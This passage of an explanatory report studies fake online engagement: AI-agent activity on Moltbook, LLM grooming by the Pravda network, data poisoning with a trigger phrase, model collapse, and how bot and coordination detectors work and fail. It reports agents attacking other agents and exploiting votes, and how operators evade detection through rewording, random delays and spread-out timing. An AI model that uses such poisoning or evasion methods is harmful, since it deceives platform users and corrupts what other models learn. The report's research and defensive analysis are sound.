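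If the two large groups of comments don't overlap, only about 2,100 to 2,700 fall outside them. The attorney general asked the state to mark the suspect comments as unverified and to consider reopening the consultation if it couldn't verify them.

### Should agencies count comments at all?

US federal agencies have to consider the relevant arguments and evidence that people submit, but they don't have to follow the majority. The government explains on Regulations.gov, its website for comments, that the process is not a vote. If an agency followed this strictly, it would treat 20,000 copies of one argument the same as a single copy, and faking the extra copies would achieve nothing.

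The number of messages officials receive still matters in practice. Board members may take a large number of emails as a sign of trouble at the next election. Some procedures also take public interest into account. In New Mexico, the attorney general wanted a ruling on whether the suspect comments should count in deciding if there was "significant public interest" in the permit.

Even when every comment is genuine, the count is a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to comment. The 20,000 emails in southern California came from at most 0.12% of the district's residents. An agency that wants to know what residents think would learn more from a survey of 1,000 people at randomly chosen addresses.

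Judging comments by their reasons instead of counting them is also difficult, because AI can now produce reasons with little effort. At two minutes each, reading 20,000 different comments would take one official about four months of full-time work. Software can group similar arguments, but an official still has to check whether the unusual ones are correct, and an AI system can invent evidence that takes hours to disprove.

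A commenter's identity also matters when the comment reports personal experience. If someone writes that fumes from a plant make their child ill, the comment has value only if the family exists. A comment that correctly identifies an error in an agency's pollution model is useful even if an AI system wrote it. Agencies could therefore accept arguments from anyone, including anonymous commenters, and check identities only for claims of personal experience.

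## What happens when AI agents post for other AI agents?

Fake reviews, streams and comments usually target people or a company's payment system. On Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, AI agents write the posts, reply to them and vote on them, while people are only supposed to watch. The site is a large public test of whether engagement signals still carry information when agents produce nearly all of them.

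### How Moltbook works

Moltbook copies Reddit's layout. Agents post in topical forums called "submolts", comment on posts, and vote them up or down. The votes add up to an agent's "karma". A screenshot of the front page by the programmer Simon Willison shows how to join. An owner sends their agent a link to a file of instructions, the agent signs itself up and sends back a link, and the owner posts on X to prove they own the agent.

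Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a timer activates the agent, by default every 30 minutes, whether or not it has anything to say. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

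At first, almost nothing kept people off Moltbook. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz obtained credentials that let him pose as any agent and edit any post, and he told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written something. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and came back on 3 February with new credentials for every agent. It later added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person, but a person can have a chatbot solve it.

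Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, and the site's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site is still running and in June claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, but far fewer post. A public archive of its activity had recorded 175,021 agents by 30 March and 179,062 by 6 May, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Daming Li, Simeng Han and Jialu Zhang, 2026) and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026). The archive gained only about 4,000 agents in those five weeks, while the number of posts grew by 700,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents that had posted or commented at least five times had already stopped by early March.

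### Conversation or broadcast?

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined Moltbook's first three and a half days. Nearly every post got a comment, typically within 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments got no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates, some advertising cryptocurrency, made up 16.1% of everything on the site.

*Agents in the Wild* (Yunbei Zhang, Kai Mei and colleagues, 2026) followed 27,269 agents over nine days and found much behavior that looked like a society. Agents discussed governance and trade, and some followed "Crustafarianism", a religion with a lobster god. But their conversations were as shallow as the ones Holtz saw. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) covered almost the same days and got a similar result.

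| Study | Period in 2026 | Comments | Sign of shallow exchange | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 115,031 | 93.5% of comments got no reply | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 345,580 | 88.8% of comments answered a post, not another comment | 4.1% |
| Ning Li | 27 January–5 February | 405,707 | 93.8% of comments answered a post, not another comment | 1.1% |
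| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 6.7 million | 85.6% of threads had no replies to comments | 3.3% |

Reciprocity is the share of links between agents that run both ways, meaning each agent has replied to the other. The studies cite figures of roughly 20% to 70% for human networks. Holtz's figure of 19.7% for agents is far above those in the other studies, perhaps because the site then had only about 6,000 active agents, so two of them were more likely to meet again. Holtz also counted replies to comments, whereas Ning Li counted only comments on posts.

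Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors on Moltbook never commented under their own posts, while on Reddit 30–40% of authors join the discussion they started. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares the two sites directly and finds that Moltbook's communities also differ less from one another in topic than Reddit's do.

However, anyone who looked only at aggregate activity could mistake the agents for people. De Marzo, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed 19 million comments and found that a few agents do most of the posting, a few posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades over time, much as in human communities.

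### Do agents respond to votes?

People who get many likes for a joke tend to tell more jokes. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents do something similar. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. Software turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let the researchers measure how far apart two sets of posts were. They then looked at the agent's next ten posts and calculated

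**net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts**

An agent that learned from votes would move away from its failures and towards its successes, so its net progress would be positive. The agents' average net progress was about zero. The results also looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, which would not have happened if the agents were following the votes.

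The agents may have had little to learn from the votes, though. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, so an agent's three "best" and three "worst" posts might differ by a vote or two, or not at all.

Agents did respond to Moltbook's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files with what agents did afterwards. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made voting a step in the checklist. After the site redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved. So the agents' lack of response to votes seems to come from how their owners and Moltbook set them up, and it may not hold for agents in general. An operator who told a swarm of agents to seek upvotes and showed them their past scores could get a very different result.

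### The timing test

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion or called for the end of humanity. Ning Li tried to find out whether people were behind them. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, he reasoned, whereas a person who tells an agent to post does so whenever they feel like it. He therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation:

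**coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap**

Ning Li scored accounts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between their posts by the average gap. Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes give a score of about 0.03, while gaps of 2, 90, 15 and 240 minutes give about 1.3. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, 36.8% scored above 1, and the rest were in between. Another 14,213 accounts had posted too little to classify.

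He then looked for the first account to mention each of six viral themes. Three themes started with irregular accounts, one with an account in the middle range, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. None started with a clearly regular account, which he takes as evidence that people were mostly responsible.

That evidence is weaker than it seems, because only four of the themes had a first account he could classify. Even if accounts that posted at regular times were as likely as others to start a theme, there would be a 29% chance (0.735⁴) that none of the four was regular. The first account to use a keyword also may not have written the post that went viral. For example, his keywords for the consciousness theme include "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction.

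The test can also misclassify accounts in both directions. A person can schedule prompts at regular intervals, and an operator can add random delays to an agent. Even an ordinary agent may look irregular, because it can check in without posting. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its check-ins, its long-run coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, and it must post on more than three-quarters of its check-ins to score below 0.5.

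Moltbook's shutdown could cause a bigger error. It lasted about 68 hours by Ning Li's timestamps, although he calls it 44. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, with ten gaps before the shutdown and ten after, including the one long gap raises its score from 0 to about 2, well within the "human" range. Ning Li does not mention excluding that gap when he describes the calculation. If he included it, that would also weaken his main check on the method, the finding that 87.7% of the accounts that posted soon after the restart were irregular.

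Zerhoudi and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They found that 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active in March posted irregularly. But scripts often work in bursts, and the busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between posts, which is too fast for a person.

The evidence of human involvement is stronger for some individual posts. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people exploited the site's poor security to create a post that appeared to rally agents to invent a secret language. But Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that comments arrived too quickly for people to have written them all, and its author's own agent produced similar ones when asked. Most of the ordinary chatter was probably automated, but any especially striking post could have started with a person.

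### One operator, many accounts

Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's data, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one operator probably ran all four. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. *When Agents Talk* (2026) profiles two more spam campaigns and sorts Moltbook's malicious activity into 74 classes.

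Votes were also open to manipulation. One agent published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending many votes at once. The highest-scoring post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 points, or about 27 for every agent they observed. Three of the top four posts came from accounts in the group of four that Ning Li had linked together. Those scores had apparently disappeared by March, since the highest score in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data is 7,858.

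In *Agents in the Wild*, posts that tried to manipulate other agents averaged 309 points, against 51 for normal posts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the site rewards attacks. But the top four posts were all attacks, with nearly 2.8 million points between them. The study counted at most 15,915 attack posts, so those four account for more than half of the 309-point average. Much of the apparent reward may have come from one operator's fake votes.

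### Loops on ordinary platforms

People and agents share most platforms, which creates a risk of a feedback loop. AI accounts reply to posts, the ranking system counts the replies as interest and shows similar posts to more people, and creators make more of whatever ranks well.

Suppose a site gets 10,000 views a week, at first split evenly between recipes and lists of tips. Every 1,000 recipe views bring 10 replies, all from people, while every 1,000 list views bring 5 replies from people and 10 from AI accounts. Each week, the site divides the next week's views in proportion to the replies. Lists get 1.5 times as many replies per view as recipes, so the ratio of list views to recipe views grows by half each week. After five weeks, lists have 88% of the views, and replies from people have fallen from 75 a week to about 56. Without the AI accounts, recipes would have ended up with 97% of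 the views, and people would have written about 98 replies a week.

Real ranking systems use many more signals and try to discount suspicious accounts, so the effect would normally be smaller. The example also assumes that AI accounts and people prefer different posts. If AI accounts replied to every post equally, they would only make popular and unpopular posts harder to tell apart.

Researchers have measured some parts of the loop. Zhen Sun, Zongmin Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector on posts from three sites:

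| Site | Flagged as AI, January 2022 | Flagged as AI, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.8% | 37.0% |
| Quora | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Reddit | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Most of the posts flagged in January 2022 were probably false alarms, like the Google reviews flagged for 2019. False alarms can't explain the much larger increase on Medium and Quora, unless the detector became less accurate on newer human writing. Reddit's small rise suggests that the increase depends heavily on the kind of site. The figures are two years old and include posts by people who used a chatbot. There are fewer good measurements of replies, even though replies would drive the loop.

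In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied 120 pages that posted AI-generated images, often without saying so. They found that Facebook's feed showed the images to people who did not follow the pages. One post received 40 million views. At least some of the engagement came from real people, so ranking systems can promote AI material without engagement from bots.

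Simulations suggest how the later steps might work. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt, 2018) simulated recommenders that learned from choices their own recommendations had influenced. Users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, 2025) simulated a simple network of language-model agents that could post, repost and follow. Even without a sophisticated recommender, a small elite attracted most of the attention and extreme voices spread further. Neither simulation combined bots with people, so neither shows how much AI replies would distort a platform that has both.

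Daming Li, Han and Zhang used Moltbook data to test how well nine recommender systems could predict which new submolt an agent would post in next. Recommending the most popular submolts worked better than one standard method of learning each agent's tastes, and adding descriptions of the agents' personas didn't improve the predictions. One of the best systems used data on which submolts tend to share visitors. If agents on a human platform behaved similarly, a recommender could learn little about individual taste from their clicks, but those clicks would still make popular content more popular.

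### Text written for AI models

Some websites seem to have hardly any human readers and may be meant for machines instead. The Pravda network, made up of about 150 sites, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The project suggested that the network's real audience might be the crawlers that collect text for AI models, and called this tactic "LLM grooming".

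A model might absorb the articles during training, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. The second route requires much less of the network, because one page can be enough if nobody else has written about the subject.

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It tested 15 claims with three kinds of prompt each, and 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles. By contrast, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed.

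The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard started from false claims that it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to produce disinformation. Its 33% therefore doesn't apply to ordinary questions about Russia. Alyukov and colleagues found that the sites mostly appeared for obscure questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. They attribute this to gaps in the available information rather than successful grooming of the chatbots. But an operator can look for such gaps and fill them, so a low average doesn't rule out success on a few chosen subjects.

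Manipulating a model through its training data may also take fewer documents than people once assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on data that included a small number of malicious documents. About 250 were enough to make every model produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Changing a model's answers about a war is harder because, unlike the trigger phrase, the war is also discussed in thousands of other documents.

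Fake engagement can also help text get into training data. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, treating the votes as a sign that people found the pages worthwhile. Developers now use more elaborate filters, but any filter that relies on popularity gives people a reason to fake popularity.

### Does training on AI output ruin models?

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for concern in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model on text written by an earlier version of itself, then repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

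When each generation of AI models learns from the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 100 expresses an unusual opinion, and the next generation learns from 100 documents drawn at random. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them contains the opinion, in which case no later generation can learn it.

However, this assumes that each generation's output replaces everything before it. On the web, new text mostly joins the old. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first generation has an error of E, then after *n* generations

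**error with replacement = n × E**

**error with accumulation ≤ (π²/6) × E, or about 1.64 × E**

After 20 generations, the error is 20 times as large if new data replaces the old, but no more than 1.64 times as large if new data is added to the old. In experiments with language models, performance also got worse when the old data was replaced and held up when data accumulated.

Developers also train on AI output deliberately, after selecting good examples or checking answers to mathematical problems, and their models have kept improving. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely. A slow loss of unusual opinions and styles is more plausible, and it would be hard to notice in tests of average performance. Fake posts add a different problem. Their operator chooses which opinions to repeat, so even a model that learned perfectly from a forum would get a wrong estimate of how many people hold each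 view.

### How much of the "dead internet" claim survives?

The "dead internet theory" spread from a 2021 forum post claiming that bots had replaced most human activity online and that governments and companies were using them to control people. There is no good evidence of such a plot. The trade described earlier consists of competing sellers, whose customers include musicians, shops, scammers and several governments with opposing aims.

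How much of the web is automated depends on what one counts. The security company Imperva reported in 2025 that software generated 51% of web traffic in 2024, but one program can request thousands of pages without posting anything. Graphite, a marketing company, ran an AI detector on 65,000 web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of new ones by late 2024. In a related analysis, it found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. The gap is even wider on the music service Deezer, which reports that AI supplies around half of new tracks but at most 3% of streams.

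AI already produces about half of new content in some places, but people still give most of their attention to other people's work. Facebook estimates that 5% of its users are fake, which is also evidence against a dead internet, even if the true share is two or three times as high. However, several of these measurements are at least a year old, and agents that can run an account by themselves have since become much cheaper and more capable.

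The theory comes closest to the truth in small spaces. Operators choose where to send their AI accounts, so those accounts can write most of the replies under one post even when the platform is 95% human.

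## How well can AI-run accounts be detected?

A platform can look for AI accounts among the replies to a post by examining each account separately or by checking for signs that several of them work together. Detectors usually do well on accounts like the ones they were trained on, but much worse on unfamiliar accounts whose operators are trying to avoid detection.

### Human judgement

People judge an account mostly by its profile and posts, and they often get it wrong. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which crowd workers correctly labelled fewer than 24% of a set of spam bots, years before language models could write a bot's posts.

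A more recent experiment put 80 bots on a purpose-built social network and recruited 225 Americans to use it, 86 of whom were active. For five days the bots promoted four positions, such as a 2% wealth tax. The AI system controlling them had learned by trial and error, with rewards for gaining followers and swaying other accounts, and penalties when an automatic detector suspended a bot.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed participants' daily reports of suspected bots. An account with one report had a 47% chance of being a bot, and an account with four reports had an 86% chance, although only seven accounts had exactly four. But participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots. They also didn't improve over the five days, perhaps because nobody told them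 whether their reports were right.

Researchers usually describe such results with two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are fake, and recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of fakes that the detector catches. A single score, F1, combines them:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

When La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to the better reporters, the participants' combined reports had a precision of 67% and a recall of 51% (an F1 of 0.58). The participants came from MTurk, the survey platform with by far the most suspected AI respondents, so some may have been careless or not human.

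Automatic detectors trained on older bots did worse, with accuracies between 39% and 56%. One labelled every account a bot and was right 51% of the time, which means that bots made up about half of the accounts in this comparison. Detectors improved a lot after training on accounts from the same experiment. The most accurate method combined several of them with the human reports and reached 80%, compared with 78% for the best combination without people. People and detectors tended to catch different bots, which is probably why combining them helped. (The paper also credits another combination with an F1 of 0.801, but the precision and recall it reports give 0.74.)

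The most accurate method had a precision of 87%, but only because half of the accounts tested were bots. It wrongly flagged roughly one in ten genuine accounts. On a platform where 5% of accounts were fake, about three out of four accounts it flagged would be genuine.

### Account features

Botometer, a bot detector for Twitter, uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts, connections and timing. It was trained on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, and it scores each new account from 0 to 5. Yang and Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media ran it on the 1,140 accounts in the fox8 botnet, which used ChatGPT to write posts, and it detected almost none of them. Botometer's training data predated ChatGPT, and each account looked fairly normal on its own.

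Researchers report much better results for newer detectors. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that processes an account's profile text with a small language model, GPT-2. A second network handles data such as follower counts, the order of the account's posts and replies, and scores from two AI-text detectors. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of the fox8 test accounts and 97.50% of those in BotSim-24, a set of simulated bots and real Reddit users. The best of 11 rival detectors scored 98.03% and 97.00%, a difference on fox8 of two accounts out of 456.

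The study's own checks suggest that these tests were too easy. TRACE-Bot still scored 98.46% on fox8 when it used only profile information, and its score on BotSim-24 rose to 99.00%. The fox8 bots had one operator and often mentioned cryptocurrency in their profiles, while the genuine accounts came from collections made years before ChatGPT. Researchers also split the accounts at random, so members of the same botnet appeared in both the training and test data. A detector can score well under these conditions by learning the quirks of one botnet, and then fail to detect a different one.

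The comparison with rival detectors is also questionable because BotRGCN, an older detector that uses connections between accounts, scored at most 69% on BotSim-24 in Wang's tests but 89.9% when Qiao and colleagues ran it.

Qiao and colleagues created BotSim-24 to find out how older methods cope with bots that run on a language model. They collected the activity of 1,907 people on six Reddit news forums, then had GPT-4o mini run 1,000 simulated accounts that spread disinformation among ordinary-looking posts. They trained and tested several detectors on this set and on older sets of Twitter accounts:

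| What the detector uses | TwiBot-20, labelled by hand | TwiBot-22, labelled less reliably | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile numbers (random forest) | 85.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Text of posts (Wei and colleagues' method) | 71.3% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Connections and other features (BotRGCN) | 86.8% | 79.6% | 89.9% |

Qiao and colleagues conclude that detection methods that work on traditional bots do worse on BotSim-24. The text method clearly does, scoring 50.8%, well below the roughly 66% that would come from labeling every account human. The profile method was less accurate than on TwiBot-20 but not TwiBot-22, and BotRGCN did better on BotSim-24 than on either older dataset. Language models seem to have weakened the evidence in an account's text and profile more than that in its connections, though the simulation may also have produced unrealistic connections.

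### AI-text detectors

Yang and Menczer also tried to detect AI-run accounts from their writing. They ran each account's tweets through a detector OpenAI offered at the time, averaged the scores, and picked the cutoff that best separated the fox8 bots from an equal number of human-run accounts. This gave an F1 of 0.84.

The same cutoff flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. A manual check of the 250 highest-scoring accounts found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" got high scores. Another detector, GPTZero, erred in the opposite direction, giving scores near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself as an AI language model.

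These detectors are old, but short posts will remain difficult to classify because they contain so little evidence. Newer detectors can fail in much the same way when the writing changes, as the review detector did when it scored 99.98% on familiar prompts but 30% on Reddit posts.

### Changes in behaviour over time

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, measured how much accounts' habits change and ignored what the accounts say. They turned each account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. An account that replied, posted and then reposted, with long pauses in between, would become p.T.r. A second string recorded whether each post contained text, links, hashtags or images. They cut these strings into segments, such as sessions separated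 by pauses, and measured how much each segment differed from earlier ones. They then gave each new account the label of the known accounts whose patterns of change were most like its own.

People's habits changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed at all, while others changed drastically, perhaps because someone had bought them for a new purpose.

| Accounts tested | F1 using behaviour change | F1 of the best alternative |
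|---|---|---|
| Older Twitter bots | 0.86 | 0.92 (Botometer) |
| 32 state-backed campaigns | 0.88 on average | 0.76 (similar posting times) |
| fox8 | 0.94 | 0.99 (similar posting times or shared reposts) |

The result for state-backed campaigns looks like the most useful, but the test was lenient. The researchers held out one account at a time and trained the classifier on all the others, so it had already seen labelled accounts from the same campaign. Accounts in one campaign changed in similar ways, while campaigns differed a lot from one another. The method should therefore help a platform that has found half of a campaign to find the rest, but the test doesn't show how well it would find a new campaign. The alternatives can look for groups without labelled examples.

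An operator can also make an agent's habits look more human by copying the timing of a real account's activity. Similarly, random delays were enough to make an agent look like a person in the timing test on Moltbook.

### How coordination detection works

Coordination detectors compare accounts with one another, so they can catch fakes that look normal individually. Most follow the same five steps:

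1. List how often each account shared each item, such as a link, hashtag or post.
2. Give rare items more weight.
3. Compare every pair of accounts.
4. Link the pairs that are unusually similar.
5. Look for clusters of linked accounts.

Rare items deserve more weight because thousands of unconnected people may share a viral video, but few will come across the same obscure blog. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) uses a standard formula for this:

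**weight of an item = ln(1 + number of accounts / number of accounts that shared it)**

Among 100,000 accounts, for example, a link that 50,000 shared would get a weight of ln 3, or 1.1, and a link that only ten shared would get ln 10,001, or 9.2. To compare two accounts, the method multiplies their weights for each item they have in common and adds the results. The rarer link therefore adds about 70 times as much as the more common one. Dividing the total by the overall size of each account's list gives a "cosine similarity", which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that shared the same items in the same proportions.

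The calculation is simpler when all items are equally popular. Suppose a site has 1,000 such links and two accounts each share 10 of them. If they choose independently, each of the first account's links has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being on the second account's list, so on average they have 10 × 10/1,000 = 0.1 links in common. If they have six in common, their similarity is 6/10, or 0.6, and the probability of that much overlap by chance is about 1 in 30 billion.

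The probability has to be tiny because the detector compares so many pairs, about 5 billion among 100,000 accounts. If every account chose its 10 links at random, around 400,000 pairs would share at least three links, so sharing three is weak evidence. But probably no pair would share six.

To find coordinated accounts on real platforms, researchers often keep a fixed share of the most similar pairs of accounts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) kept the top 0.5% when it compared accounts by what they reposted. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts in five ways, including by hashtags, links, vocabulary and images, and kept only the top 0.001% of similarities. Keeping a fixed share always labels some accounts as coordinated, even on a platform with no campaigns. It is safer to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance and link only the pairs that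 clearly exceed it.

Researchers can also score accounts on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) gradually raised the cutoff and scored each account by the value at which it became disconnected from the others.

### Real people who look coordinated

The 1-in-30-billion figure assumes that people choose links independently, but friends and political allies don't. Suppose a campaign group emails its members a list of 20 articles, and each member shares 10 of them. Two members would have five articles in common on average, and about a third of pairs would have six or more. A detector would correctly identify these accounts as connected, but they belong to real people who believe in what they are sharing.

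*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* describes one cluster of accounts that reposted messages supporting the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, and another that reposted messages against them. Similar reposts can't show whether either cluster consisted of fake accounts, paid staff or committed volunteers. A platform can also check evidence that outsiders don't have, such as whether 50 accounts were registered with the same batch of phone numbers or run on the same devices.

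### Different words, same target

AI-run accounts can evade a search for copied text by varying their wording, but it's harder for them to vary what they promote. Accounts pushing a particular hotel, song or candidate eventually have to mention it, link to it or like posts about it. The fox8 accounts wrote different tweets but reposted much the same material, which is why comparing their reposts worked so well.

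In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much an operator can hide. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East between March and August 2025. They added fake campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the saved data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each fake channel imitated a real one, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and posted one or four messages for the campaign.

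The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Score on an easy campaign | Score after a cheap change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy | 0.36–0.53 when they reword |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when spread over six hours |
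| The same link | 1.00 when posts include it | No better than guessing without it |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vague post a day |

The detector that looks for similar meaning can match a claim with a paraphrase or even a Russian translation. It found every campaign that posted four messages a day. Quieter campaigns with vague claims still got high scores, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake on average, because some real channels resembled one another even more.

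When the detector caught 80% of the quietest campaign, it also flagged 17% of the real channels, or roughly 30 real channels for eight fakes. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect reports from public sources, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A simpler detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements look coordinated, and some of them may be coordinated.

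Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents played 100 of the real channels. Every detector failed there, including the one that had found all the busy campaigns in the real data. The simulated channels reacted to the same news in the same style, so by the detector's measure they were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels. Simulations like this are poor tests of such detectors. Real campaigns may also become harder to find if more people use language models to write their posts and genuine posts grow more alike.

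Some simulated channels picked up the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words, and detectors flagged many of these channels too. If the same thing happened on a real platform, people fooled by the campaign would be among the most likely to be falsely accused.

### Where do the labels come from?

A detector's measured accuracy is unreliable unless researchers know which accounts are fake, and they rarely do. People label bots unreliably. Platform suspensions cover only the accounts that platforms caught, so a detector trained on them may miss the same accounts the platforms did. In simulations, researchers know which accounts are bots, but those bots may not behave like the ones in real campaigns. Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* that their simulated bots differed from both real bots and people in their language and connections.

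| Study | How researchers knew which accounts were fake | On a major platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory on Social Media (fox8) | Accidental refusals from ChatGPT and links to the same websites | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (TRACE-Bot) | The fox8 labels, and simulation | Only the fox8 accounts |
| Ariyarathne and colleagues | Older labels, Twitter's takedowns and the fox8 labels | Yes |
| La Gatta and colleagues | An AI system ran the bots for the experiment | No, on a purpose-built network |
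| Antonakaki and Ioannidis (TeleTwin) | The researchers created the campaigns | No, in saved Telegram data |

None of these studies tested a detector on AI-run accounts that were active on a major platform and whose operator the researchers knew for certain. The Fox8 botnet comes closest, but its operator was careless and the data are from 2023. Three of the five studies use it, so much of what researchers know about detecting real AI-run accounts comes from one botnet.

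Collecting better examples of AI-run accounts has become harder. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that researchers might be unable to repeat their analysis or find new botnets the same way. Releasing realistic bots on a live platform would deceive its users, as the secret Reddit experiment did. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) avoids this by copying real posts from Bluesky into a closed environment where only AI agents respond, but its bots are still simulated.

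A better test would use accounts like those the NATO centre exposed by buying fake engagement on live platforms. Researchers could run published detectors on such accounts and on ordinary accounts from the same month, before the platforms remove any. AI companies could also help by sharing examples from the influence operations they ban, since they can sometimes see both the operator's instructions and the resulting posts.

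The published results may understate what platforms can do, because platforms see sign-in records, devices and phone numbers that outside researchers don't. But TikTok and Instagram removed few of the fake accounts in the NATO experiment, so this data alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

### Ban the account or discount its likes?

A mistaken ban can cut someone off from their contacts, their audience and sometimes their income. If a detector flags one side of a political argument more often, mistaken bans can also silence that side. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for platforms, because missed fakes let harm spread but false alarms erode users' trust.

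Instead of banning accounts suspected of fake engagement, platforms can give them less influence on rankings. Suppose 1,000 accounts like a post, and a detector correctly estimates that each has a 60% chance of being fake. Banning them all would remove about 400 real people. Counting each like as 0.4 of a like would give a total of 400, which is about the number of likes from real people.

A platform could also count a cluster of similar accounts by its effective sample size. If 500 accounts have an average correlation of 0.05, their likes would count as about 19 independent ones. This would be reasonable even for members of a real campaign group, because likes from like-minded people are weak evidence of whether strangers would enjoy the post. It would be unfair in a petition, where each real person should count once.

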